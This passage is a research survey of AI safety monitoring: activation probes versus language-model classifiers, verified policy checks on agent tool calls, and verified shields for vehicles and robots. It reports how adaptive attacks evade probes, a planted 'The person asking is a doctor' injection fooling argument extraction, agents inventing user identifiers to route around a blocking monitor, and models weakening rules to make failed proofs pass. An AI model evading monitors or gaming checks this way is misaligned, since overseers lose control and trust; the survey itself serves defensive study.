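An attention probe averages over tokens with weights that depend on the activations, so relevant tokens can count for more. Across a million tokens, however, the harmless ones still outweighed the relevant ones. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes this average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest result. A short harmful passage can then raise the score, while a single odd token has less effect. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

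AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched for a better probe design. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible result. All of this computation happens offline, and the winning probe takes no more compute to run than the others.

The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier. Its weighted error was 2.6 percent, against 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7 percent for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe's error is low because the weighting favors ordinary traffic, where it rarely makes mistakes, but it missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns.

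A cascade that deferred about 8 percent of cases to Flash had the lowest error, better than the probe or Flash alone, probably because the two fail on different prompts. Flash raised false alarms on 14 percent of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, about twice the probe's rate, but missed half as many of the attacks spread over several turns. At 8 percent deferral, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the factor of 10,000 applies only to a probe alone. Another setting did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars overlap at most of these settings, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact order.

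Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they suspect that doing so may be impossible. For the attacks in the last column of the table, a language model rewrote known requests to avoid detection. The selected probe missed 42.5 percent of them, and Flash missed a fifth.

Anthropic's results look much stronger than Google's, but the two companies measured different things. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if it worked on most of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, a topic that rarely comes up in ordinary traffic. Google counted every prompt that got through, in a field where attackers and defenders make nearly the same requests.

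### Probes compared with language-model classifiers

Studies differ on how large a separate classifier must be to match a probe. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the guarded model. With the improved training method of 2026, a probe nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but this is less of a problem for a first stage than for a classifier that refuses requests itself.

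Probes have a particular advantage over text-based monitors when the text is misleading. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tests whether a monitor can predict from a model's written reasoning that its final answer will be unsafe. A linear probe on the model's activations scored 13 points higher than the best text-based monitor on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Much of the gap came from cases where the reasoning seemed safe but the answer was unsafe, or the reverse.

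Language models still do better than the probe on requests unlike its training data. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on long sessions in which Beam worked as an agent. On a public benchmark of 1,000 isolated harmful requests, the probe detected 78.7 percent, and it flagged 5.7 percent of harmless requests. Kimi K3 detected 75.5 percent but flagged only 2.9 percent of the harmless requests. At equally low false-alarm rates, all three language models tested detected more harmful requests than the probe. The probe's large lead on agent sessions therefore reflects its specialised training as much as the value of activations.

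Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, even though the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Given Google's results, an attacker who could practise against it would probably do better.

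Two methods lie between a probe and a separate language model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends asking the model a question about the text and running a probe on the resulting activations. This takes more computation than an ordinary probe but needs fewer labelled examples. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment after each of its responses. Claude has already processed the conversation, so this adds only a brief instruction and a few words of output. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Because the assessment comes after the response, it is better suited to finding misuse than to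 preventing it.

### Probes in production

Even a tiny classifier slows a model that is serving many users at once. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the processors, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6 percent, but output per processor was about 20 percent lower because of the extra processor. Sharing is therefore cheaper, and a separate processor is worth adding only if reducing the delay matters more than saving hardware.

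The operator also has to decide what happens when a score arrives late. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source program that can run a probe in the path of the answer, where it can stop the next token, or alongside it, where it adds no delay but can only report. For a probe in the path, the operator sets a time limit and chooses whether the text passes or stops when the limit expires. This is the fallback decision from the first section, and letting the text pass leaves an overloaded server with no check.

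By late 2026, several companies used probes in their systems, usually as one layer among others. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped the misuse probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic designed its probe-and-classifier cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, agents that investigate them, and people who respond. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models rather than misuse by customers.

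Preparing to detect misbehaviour by the model is harder, because developers have few real examples to label. It is also becoming more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Anthropic's interpretability researchers are therefore developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and some of the company's production monitors already use them. As of December 2026, Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

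## Rules for software agents, verified before use

Rules for software agents are often easier to define than harmful requests. A company might let its agent send money only to known recipients, or require a customer's confirmation before the agent cancels an order. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs with named arguments such as an amount and a recipient, so ordinary code can often check whether a call complies.

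Many developers put the written policy into the model's instructions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the agent completes the task but violates the policy along the way, and the tool carries out the call anyway. The alternative is to translate the policy into code or logical rules and prove properties of them before deployment, then check every proposed call against them. Most of these rules need only the call and a few facts about who is asking, whereas a shield, which does something similar for a robot, needs a model of how the world responds to actions.

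### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a hospital's agent answers staff questions by querying databases, and the policy contains this sentence:

Nurses may read the vital signs and medication databases, but no others.

A programmer or a language model turns the sentence into a function with two arguments, the role of the person asking and the list of databases that the query would read. The function returns "allow" or "deny". The formal rule for it has two parts:

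- Precondition (what must be true before the function runs): the role is one that the hospital uses, and the list contains at least one database.
- Postcondition (what must be true of the result): the function returns "allow" if and only if the role may read every database on the list.

A first version of the function might check only the first database on the list. It would pass any test with a single database. A program verifier covers all possible arguments, so it would reject this version, and might give the counterexample of a nurse whose query reads vital signs and billing. Once the function checks the whole list, the verifier can prove the postcondition for lists of any length.

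After deployment, a nurse asks what a patient's medication cost. The agent proposes a query that reads the medication and billing databases. The function receives "nurse" and the names of both databases, and returns "deny" because nurses may not read billing, so the query never runs.

The proof applies only when the precondition holds. If the list of databases is empty, the condition that a nurse may read every database on it is trivially true, so the function would return "allow". If a faulty component failed to identify the databases a query uses and passed on an empty list, the query would go through. It is safer to make the function deny empty lists and to prove that it does.

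### How VeriGuard builds and enforces a policy

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, automated this process at Google. A language model receives a security request in plain language and a description of the agent. It writes a policy function in Python, lists the arguments that the function needs, and separately writes the constraints that the function must satisfy. The system then refines both in three stages:

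1. Clarification: a model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and asks the user about them. In the hospital example, it might ask whether a student nurse counts as a nurse. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
2. Testing: a model writes tests for typical, borderline and invalid inputs. The system revises the function until it passes or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
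3. Proof: a model adds the constraints to the code as preconditions and postconditions, and Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove them. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the function or the constraints.

Revising the constraints is sometimes necessary, but it is also risky, because a model can make a failed proof succeed by weakening the rule.

During operation, the system intercepts each action and runs the policy function before the action takes effect. Miculicich and colleagues compared four responses to a violation, and a combination of two of them, on agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and were under attack:

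| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action but let the agent continue | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call and return no result | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and stop the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Asking the agent for a new plan keeps it useful, but it can still take the unsafe action. Stopping the call as well prevents this.

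### Results on three benchmarks

The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, which covers ten agents in fields such as finance and commerce. Attackers insert malicious instructions into the user's prompt, the results of tool calls or the agent's memory, or plant a hidden trigger in its planning. On average, 50 to 64 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard.

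A much simpler guardrail also stopped every attack. It received the same information as VeriGuard but asked a language model directly whether each action complied with the policy. The two differed in how many of the original tasks the agents completed:

| Agent's model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Simple guardrail | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
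| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard beat the guardrail by 12 to 23 percentage points, but with Claude Sonnet 4 the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one. Miculicich and colleagues attribute the advantage over the guardrail to blocking only the malicious part of an action. The choice of response alone can move task completion from 0 to 63 percent, so much of the gain may come from that choice and little from the proof.

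The researchers also added the stages one at a time. The first draft of the policy function cut the average attack success rate from 53.5 percent to about 10 percent, and the rate reached zero before the proof stage. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks. The proof could still matter for inputs that are in neither the tests nor the benchmark, such as the nurse's query for two databases.

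The other two benchmarks test access control. EICU-AC has a hospital agent much like the one in the example, with ten databases and several roles. In Mind2Web-SC, agents use websites under rules about what each user may do.

| Method | Hospital: accuracy | Hospital: violations caught | Web: accuracy | Web: violations caught | Web: blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded rules | 81.0% | 90.7% | 77.5% | 58.0% | 95.1% |
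| LLaMA-Guard 3 | 48.7% | not given | 56.0% | 13.0% | 93.0% |
| AgentMonitor | 82.3% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| AGrail | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| VeriGuard with GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

VeriGuard made no mistakes on the hospital benchmark. On the web benchmark, it caught slightly more violations than AGrail, which keeps a memory of earlier safety checks, but raised more false alarms. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and GuardAgent used the older GPT-4, so the comparison partly reflects differences between models.

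If Nagini proved the web policies, the remaining errors must have come from something the proof doesn't cover. Either the formal rule misstated the policy, or the function received the wrong arguments.

### Who fills in the arguments

The policy function needs a role and a list of databases, but an agent produces text. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's input, output and context and fills in the arguments, so every check includes a model call. That call accounts for nearly all of c in the formula from the first section, and the function's own running time adds little. Miculicich and colleagues report no latencies.

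This step can also go wrong, for example if a patient's file contains the planted sentence "The person asking is a doctor" and the model fills in "doctor". The function then allows the query, as it was proved to do. The conditional guarantee assumes correct arguments as part of assumption A, but nothing here proves that the arguments are correct.

Developers can avoid this by taking facts from sources that the agent cannot influence. For example, they can get the role from the hospital's login system. *NOMOS* collects facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. Its checks take microseconds and need no model call. However, users can lie and tool results can contain false information, so developers still have to decide which source to trust for each fact.

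### Cedar and AgentSpec

Python is hard to verify because a Python program can do almost anything. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that can express only authorisation rules. The hospital's sentence could become:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"nurse",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Group::"nurseDatabases"
);
```

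Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The application supplies the role and the resource from its own records. Each request names one resource, so a query that reads two databases needs two checks.

Because the language has no general loops, a program can translate any set of valid rules into a logical formula that a solver can, in principle, always decide. Engineers can then check whether two versions of a policy allow exactly the same requests. For an example to-do list application, the solver found that a rewritten rule would stop interns from viewing their own lists, which the old rules allowed. These checks averaged 75 milliseconds, fast enough for engineers to repeat them after every edit.

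The runtime check is faster still. With the rules and data already in memory, the median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds in one example application and about 11 in another. Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other authorisation languages.

AWS now uses Cedar for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool request against the rules. Users can write rules in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar. AWS then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

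Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents. For example, Cedar alone cannot enforce a rule that a nurse must confirm a patient's identity before opening the file. The application could record the confirmation and pass it to Cedar as a fact, but the analysis would not check whether that record is correct. AWS has since introduced Dogwood, a language for limiting the rate, order and cumulative effect of tool calls, and describes it in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

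Other systems, such as *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), use rules without proving them correct. AgentSpec lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule applies before any money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. The conditions are ordinary Python functions, so they can inspect almost anything.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90 percent of unsafe code executions. The rules also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions it was given. Without them, it had carried out up to 79 percent in some categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The rule against unsafe deserialisation, a risky way of loading stored data, flagged 24 programs, but human inspectors judged all of them harmless.

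### What a check costs and how far ahead it looks

AgentSpec took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for the household robot and 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent. A hundred checks at 2.8 milliseconds each would add about 0.3 seconds to the code agent's average run of 25.4 seconds. The difference between Cedar's microseconds and AgentSpec's milliseconds is therefore unimportant for most agents, but an extra model call for each action can add a noticeable delay.

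Few developers publish such figures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and compares the reported overheads of six enforcement systems. Only AgentSpec's overhead was reported in milliseconds, and none of the 38 studies reported how much enforcement lengthens a whole task.

Translating the rules offline adds little computation per decision if the system saves the result. In a harness for in-car assistants, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) stores the translated rules under a code calculated from the policy text, so the system doesn't have to repeat the translation in later turns.

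Dantas and colleagues also write that a static proof can cover every possible run of an agent if a developer fixes its workflow in advance as a graph of steps. They cite AgentProof, which checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55 percent failed a policy that requires human approval. But most deployed agents choose each step as they go, so there is no complete graph to check.

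Checking each action works for these agents, but the check can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet. The rules allow the hospital agent to read a medication record and later send an email, but harm arises if the email contains the record. VeriGuard's proof doesn't solve this, because it covers the policy function for all arguments but not the sequence of actions the agent will choose. A rule that tracks earlier actions could block the email, but only after the agent has read the record.

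Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its work safely. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often invented user identifiers to try another. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax" but rate the evidence very uncertain because it comes from one study of two open-weight models.

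Enforcing rules doesn't have to reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Another system in the review, Agent-C, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its tool call, and steers it towards a call that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. VeriGuard's results also suggest that agents complete more tasks when the system helps them find a permitted alternative.

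### The rule and what people meant

A proof establishes that the code meets the formal rule, but not that the rule expresses what the hospital meant. Suppose the policy is "Nurses may read the records of their patients", and the translation loses the word "their". The function then lets every nurse read every patient's record, as the postcondition requires, so the proof succeeds. VeriGuard can have this problem because language models write both the function and the constraints from the same request, and can make the same mistake in both. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the constraints by hand.

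*interwhen* (2026) uses a stronger proof tool but has the same gap. A language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, along with a proof that the program and the specification agree. The proof does not refer to the original policy text, so it cannot show that the specification matches the policy.

In *AutoCedar* (2026), meeting a formal target was easier than capturing the intent. The system wrote Cedar rules that met the target on all 221 tasks that came with one. On 200 cases that tested whether it captured the intent, its rules were equivalent to the reference policy 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the same model wrote the rules directly.

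Dantas and colleagues cite much lower figures for a harder kind of translation, from descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a syntax check would still miss output that is valid but has the wrong meaning.

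In AgentSpec's experiments, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from examples and descriptions of the risks. These rules caught 87 percent of risky code, but some protected only the system files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, a vague instruction to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results became a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Each of these rules would be easy to implement correctly, and proving the implementation correct would not reveal the mistake in the rule.

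People are more likely to notice a mistake in a rule when they see a concrete case. A hospital manager may not notice a missing condition in a formula, but would probably object to an example in which a nurse opens the file of a patient on another ward. Cedar's solver can produce such examples when two versions of a policy differ, but it needs a second version to compare and won't reveal a misunderstanding that both versions share. Checking the rules also can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include.

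### Monitors whose own code is machine-checked

Even a correct rule can fail if the program that enforces it has a bug. The Cedar team proved properties of the language's design in Lean, but a separate Rust program makes the decisions. The team compares the two on large numbers of random inputs and has found nearly two dozen bugs this way. This testing is good evidence that the Rust program follows the design, but it doesn't prove it.

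Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, close this gap for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer describes a condition in Copilot, such as the average of the last five temperature readings falling below 18 degrees, and a compiler turns it into a C program. CopilotVerifier then proves that this C program matches the description, meaning that both raise the same alarms with the same values at every step, for every possible sequence of inputs. The proof also shows either that neither can crash or that both crash on the same inputs.

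Verifying each output avoids the need to verify the compiler itself, and the team built the tool in just under a year. The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory use. In one case, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, whereas Copilot defines it as 0. Ordinary tests could miss an error that small, but it could still affect when a monitor raises an alarm.

Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the C code implements the monitor correctly, from validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces the property people intended. CopilotVerifier does only verification. One advantage of its monitors over VeriGuard is that they read numbers directly from the vehicle's sensors, so no language model has to interpret the inputs.

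*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor is a Lean program and the proofs are about that program, so there is no second implementation to compare. It uses distance, speed, contact force and an emergency signal to classify each situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. The robot then continues, slows down, or makes a protective or emergency stop. Rashid proved that the robot continues at full speed only when the monitor classifies the situation as safe, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy permits.

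These theorems guarantee how the system responds to the monitor's classification, but not that the classification matches the actual danger. If an engineer sets the stopping distance to one centimetre, every theorem still holds, yet the robot may keep moving until it is almost touching someone. Rashid leaves the thresholds to whoever installs the system, and the proof doesn't cover the sensors either. The monitor has handled seven scripted scenarios as expected but has not yet run on a physical robot.

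## When proofs stay valid after the system or its surroundings change

A safety proof is about a model, so it shows that the real system is safe only as far as the model describes it adequately, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. A model that was adequate at launch may become inadequate as brakes wear, developers retrain policies and companies rewrite their rules. Whether a stored proof still holds after such a change depends on whether it relied on the part that changed.

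### What each proof depends on

| Stored result | Agent replaced or retrained | Surroundings or hardware change | Sensors change | Specification changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield computed from an environment model | Still valid | Recompute | Recheck how readings become states | Recompute |
| Barrier function | Still valid | Prove again | Recheck how readings become states | Prove again |
| Map of the inputs on which one policy is safe | Verify again | Still true of the policy, but may no longer prevent accidents | Verify again | Verify again |
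| Verified rule for an agent's tool calls | Still valid | Still valid unless the tools change | Recheck where the arguments come from | Prove again |

A shield computed from an environment model does not depend on the agent, so developers can replace the agent and keep the shield. The maps that Corsi and colleagues used to decide when to call a shield record facts about one policy's outputs, so developers cannot rely on them after retraining changes those outputs. In FEARL, which puts a small verified network behind a foundation model, developers can replace the foundation model without repeating the analysis, but they have to repeat it if they retrain the small network.

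Changing a sensor or its position can cause harm without making any theorem false. If a mechanic mounts a car's distance sensor two metres further back, every reading overstates the gap ahead by two metres. The theorem about the gap is still true, but the runtime check applies it to the wrong distance.

A proof stays valid after any change that keeps the real system within what the model allowed. For example, a car with better brakes can keep its old barrier function, though the function will be more cautious than necessary. Relaxing the specification also leaves the proof valid, because a system that meets the stricter version also meets the looser one.

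### The stored function on a wet road

The barrier function for the braking car was h = d − v²/(2a), with a = 5 m/s². Suppose rain reduces a to 3 m/s². The car now needs 400/6 = 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 40. At a gap of 60 metres, the stored function still gives a margin of 60 − 40 = 20 metres, but the true value is 60 − 66.7 = −6.7. Even if the car brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

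Relying on the stored function makes the crash worse. With γ = 1, the check lets the car hold its speed when it is 60 metres from the obstacle. If the driver keeps asking for more speed than the check allows, the required braking rises over about one second to 3 m/s², the most the wet road can provide. By then the car is 40.7 metres from the obstacle and moving at 18.3 m/s. Even braking as hard as it can from there, it hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s, with more than twice the energy it would have had without relying on the stored function.

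### Checking the model during operation

One remedy is to test continually whether the real system still behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that derives these tests from the model automatically and proves them correct. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the water level x, then sets a flow f between −1 and 1 litres per second. It runs again after at most ε seconds, so f must be at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At that maximum flow, the tank would be just full after ε seconds.

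ModelPlex compares two consecutive measurements and checks whether the model allows the step between them, because checking only whether the water is below m would raise the alarm too late. For the tank, the new level must equal the old level plus f times the elapsed time, the elapsed time must be at most ε, and the flow must satisfy the controller's rule.

The conditions come from an incomplete proof. Before deployment, a theorem prover tries to show that the model can get from any earlier state to any later state. This is false in general, so the proof cannot be completed, and the conditions left unproved become the runtime check. When the measurements satisfy these conditions, the proof is complete for that step. The checks use ordinary arithmetic, and for four example systems, including a cruise control and a ground robot, the automatically generated checks on the controller contained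 between 12 and 163 operators.

Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors at different points in the control cycle:

- The *model monitor* runs at the start of a cycle and checks whether the last step fitted the model.
- The *controller monitor* checks a command before the system carries it out, much as a shield does.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the command would still be safe until the next cycle if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

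If any of them fails, the system switches to a verified fallback, such as draining the tank.

In a simulation with a two-second cycle and a maximum level of 1, the controller commanded too much inflow after four seconds, and the controller monitor overrode it by draining the tank. Between seconds 12 and 14, the tank received an extra inflow of 0.05 units per second that was not in the model. The controller's command was correct, so the controller monitor accepted it. The model monitor detected the difference at second 14 and triggered the fallback. This was soon enough because the disturbance could raise the level by only 0.1 in one cycle.

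An exact model would cause constant false alarms in a real tank, where sensors are imprecise and clocks drift. Engineers therefore build the expected errors into the model, which shrinks the set of permitted commands. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware. Their proofs don't establish that the physical surroundings match the model, so their monitors check this during operation.

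### Detecting a change in time

A monitor helps only if it detects the change while the fallback can still work. In the wet-road example, the check requires braking of less than 3 m/s² during the first second after the 60-metre mark. The brakes deliver it, so every step fits the dry-road model. The first deviation appears when the computer requests more than 3 m/s² and the car doesn't slow that quickly. By then the car needs 55.5 metres to stop and has 40.7, so even a model monitor that reacted instantly would be too late.

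The state at the end of the delay has to lie in the certified set of the changed system. If detecting the change and applying the brakes takes τ seconds, during which the car keeps its speed v, the gap at the start must be at least

vτ + v²/(2a′)

where a′ is the braking strength after the change. With a delay of half a second, a speed of 20 m/s and a′ = 3, this is 76.7 metres. A designer could require that gap at all times, but then the car would always drive as if the road were wet.

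The alternative is to look for the change earlier. A car that never brakes hard collects no data on how hard it can brake. Braking fully for 0.2 seconds as a test would slow it by 1 m/s on a dry road and by 0.6 m/s on a wet one. If the car runs this test while the obstacle is still far enough away, it can adjust its braking in time. A rain sensor might provide the same information without the jolt, though only indirectly.

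ModelPlex addresses the problem with a prediction monitor, which needs a limit, known in advance, on how far reality can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no method can guarantee safety without such a limit. If engineers know that a never falls below 3, the monitor can intervene early. If they don't, they can only use a check that triggers the fallback once a measurement shows a deviation, which may be too late.

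### Leaving a number open in the proof

Engineers can avoid a new proof for every road surface by proving safety for a whole range of braking strengths. The derivation of h works for any positive a, so the proof can use a symbol and leave the number to be inserted later. It even works if nobody knows a exactly. Let a₋ be a value that the true braking strength is certain to reach or exceed. Then

h = d − v²/(2a₋)

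is safe, and it permits more as a₋ rises towards the true value.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing shields of this kind. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. A command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers every possible value of θ and φ and refers only to bounds on them. While the train runs, a separate program uses measurements of its acceleration to tighten the bounds, and the shield uses the latest ones.

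Noisy measurements make it hard to choose a safe bound. Suppose each measurement of the car's full braking has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the designers accept a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound is wrong. With a single reading of 5 m/s², they can set a₋ = 3.96 m/s² and must allow 50.5 metres for the car to stop from 20 m/s. With sixteen readings that average 5 m/s², they can set a₋ = 4.74 m/s² and allow 42.2 metres.

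Each new bound uses part of a fixed *safety budget*, the total probability of error the designers are willing to accept. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its last bounds. The learning agent can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but only without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could discard unfavourable readings and keep the one that permits the most speed.

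Feng and colleagues tested agents on four simulated tasks, and no agent with a shield crashed during or after training. On a railway with unknown slopes, an agent whose shield learned from measurements earned an average score of 9.1, compared with 5.8 for one whose shield kept its initial bounds. An agent without a shield scored 10.0 but crashed about 103 times in training. In a task based on the aircraft system ACAS X, the agent with the learning shield scored 6.6, the one with the fixed shield scored 4.5, and the one without a shield scored 6.7 but crashed about 25 times even after training. Shielding took up at most 15 percent of training time.

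In a third task, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. It learned to switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge. As with testing the brakes early, the agent acts to get information that the shield needs. With fixed bounds, the shielded robot never learned to cross.

The absence of crashes is evidence that the proofs and the program are correct, but the simulated worlds were designed to meet the shield's assumptions. One assumption is that the unknown numbers stay the same throughout a run, so the method only ever tightens their bounds. If a car learns on a dry road that a₋ = 4.74 and then drives into the rain, the bound is false and the method cannot loosen it.

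Feng and colleagues allow an unknown to vary with position if it does so gradually. In the railway task, the proof assumes a limit on how much the slope's effect can change per metre. As the train moves, the shield loosens its bound on that effect at this rate until new measurements tighten it again. Engineers could treat friction the same way if it changed slowly along a road. But friction changes almost instantly at the edge of a puddle, and the limit per metre would have to be so large that old measurements would be useless.

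### Computing a family of certified sets

Most systems have no formula into which an engineer can insert a new parameter value. For these systems, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat the changeable parameter β as an extra state variable that stays constant, and solve the reachability problem once for the enlarged system. The solution is a value function V(x, β), where x is the original state. At runtime, the computer inserts the current β and immediately gets the certified set for that value.

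Borquez and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the value function, because the extra variable would make a grid much larger. For a problem with three state variables and one changeable number, training took 75 minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as it took without the extra variable.

In that problem, a vehicle tries to escape a pursuer. Halfway through the simulation, an engine failure cuts the vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, and the full rate later returns. A controller with the updated value function narrowly avoided a collision. A controller with the original function didn't treat the situation as dangerous, so it continued towards its destination and began to evade too late.

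The successful escape is weaker evidence than it looks. When the engine failed, the pursuer could already force a collision if the failure lasted. The updated controller delayed the collision as long as possible, and the engine recovered before it happened. This is the delay problem again. The value function gives the certified set for a vehicle whose turning rate stays at its current value, so it doesn't keep the vehicle out of states where a failure would be fatal. To prevent that, designers would have to include possible failures in the model, which would shrink the certified set even while the engine works.

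The method also requires someone to anticipate which quantity might change and a way to measure it during operation. Because the network is only trained, its certified set comes without a proof unless a verifier can confirm it. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same technique for driving near people. One quantity that can change there is how much confidence to place in the car's prediction of what a human driver will do, and the set of places the human might reach changes with that confidence.

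### Proving safety for a set of models

The third remedy needs no measurement during operation. Engineers prove safety for a set of models, and the proof remains valid as long as one of those models describes the real system.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a set from recorded data. A standard shield needs exact transition probabilities, which are rarely available. Their method estimates each probability from the data and adds a margin on both sides:

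η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the data, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval does not contain the true probability. The shield then assumes the worst-case probabilities within the intervals.

The staircase robot shows how much data this takes. Its model has ten possible transitions, so for 99 percent confidence in all of them, δ is 0.001 for each. Advancing from Far has a true risk of 3.8 percent over three steps, and the threshold is 5 percent. If the observed frequencies happen to match the true ones, the shield reaches these verdicts:

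| Observations of each action in each state | Margin η | Worst-case risk of advancing from Far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 19.9% | Blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 7.8% | Blocked |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 4.9% | Permitted |

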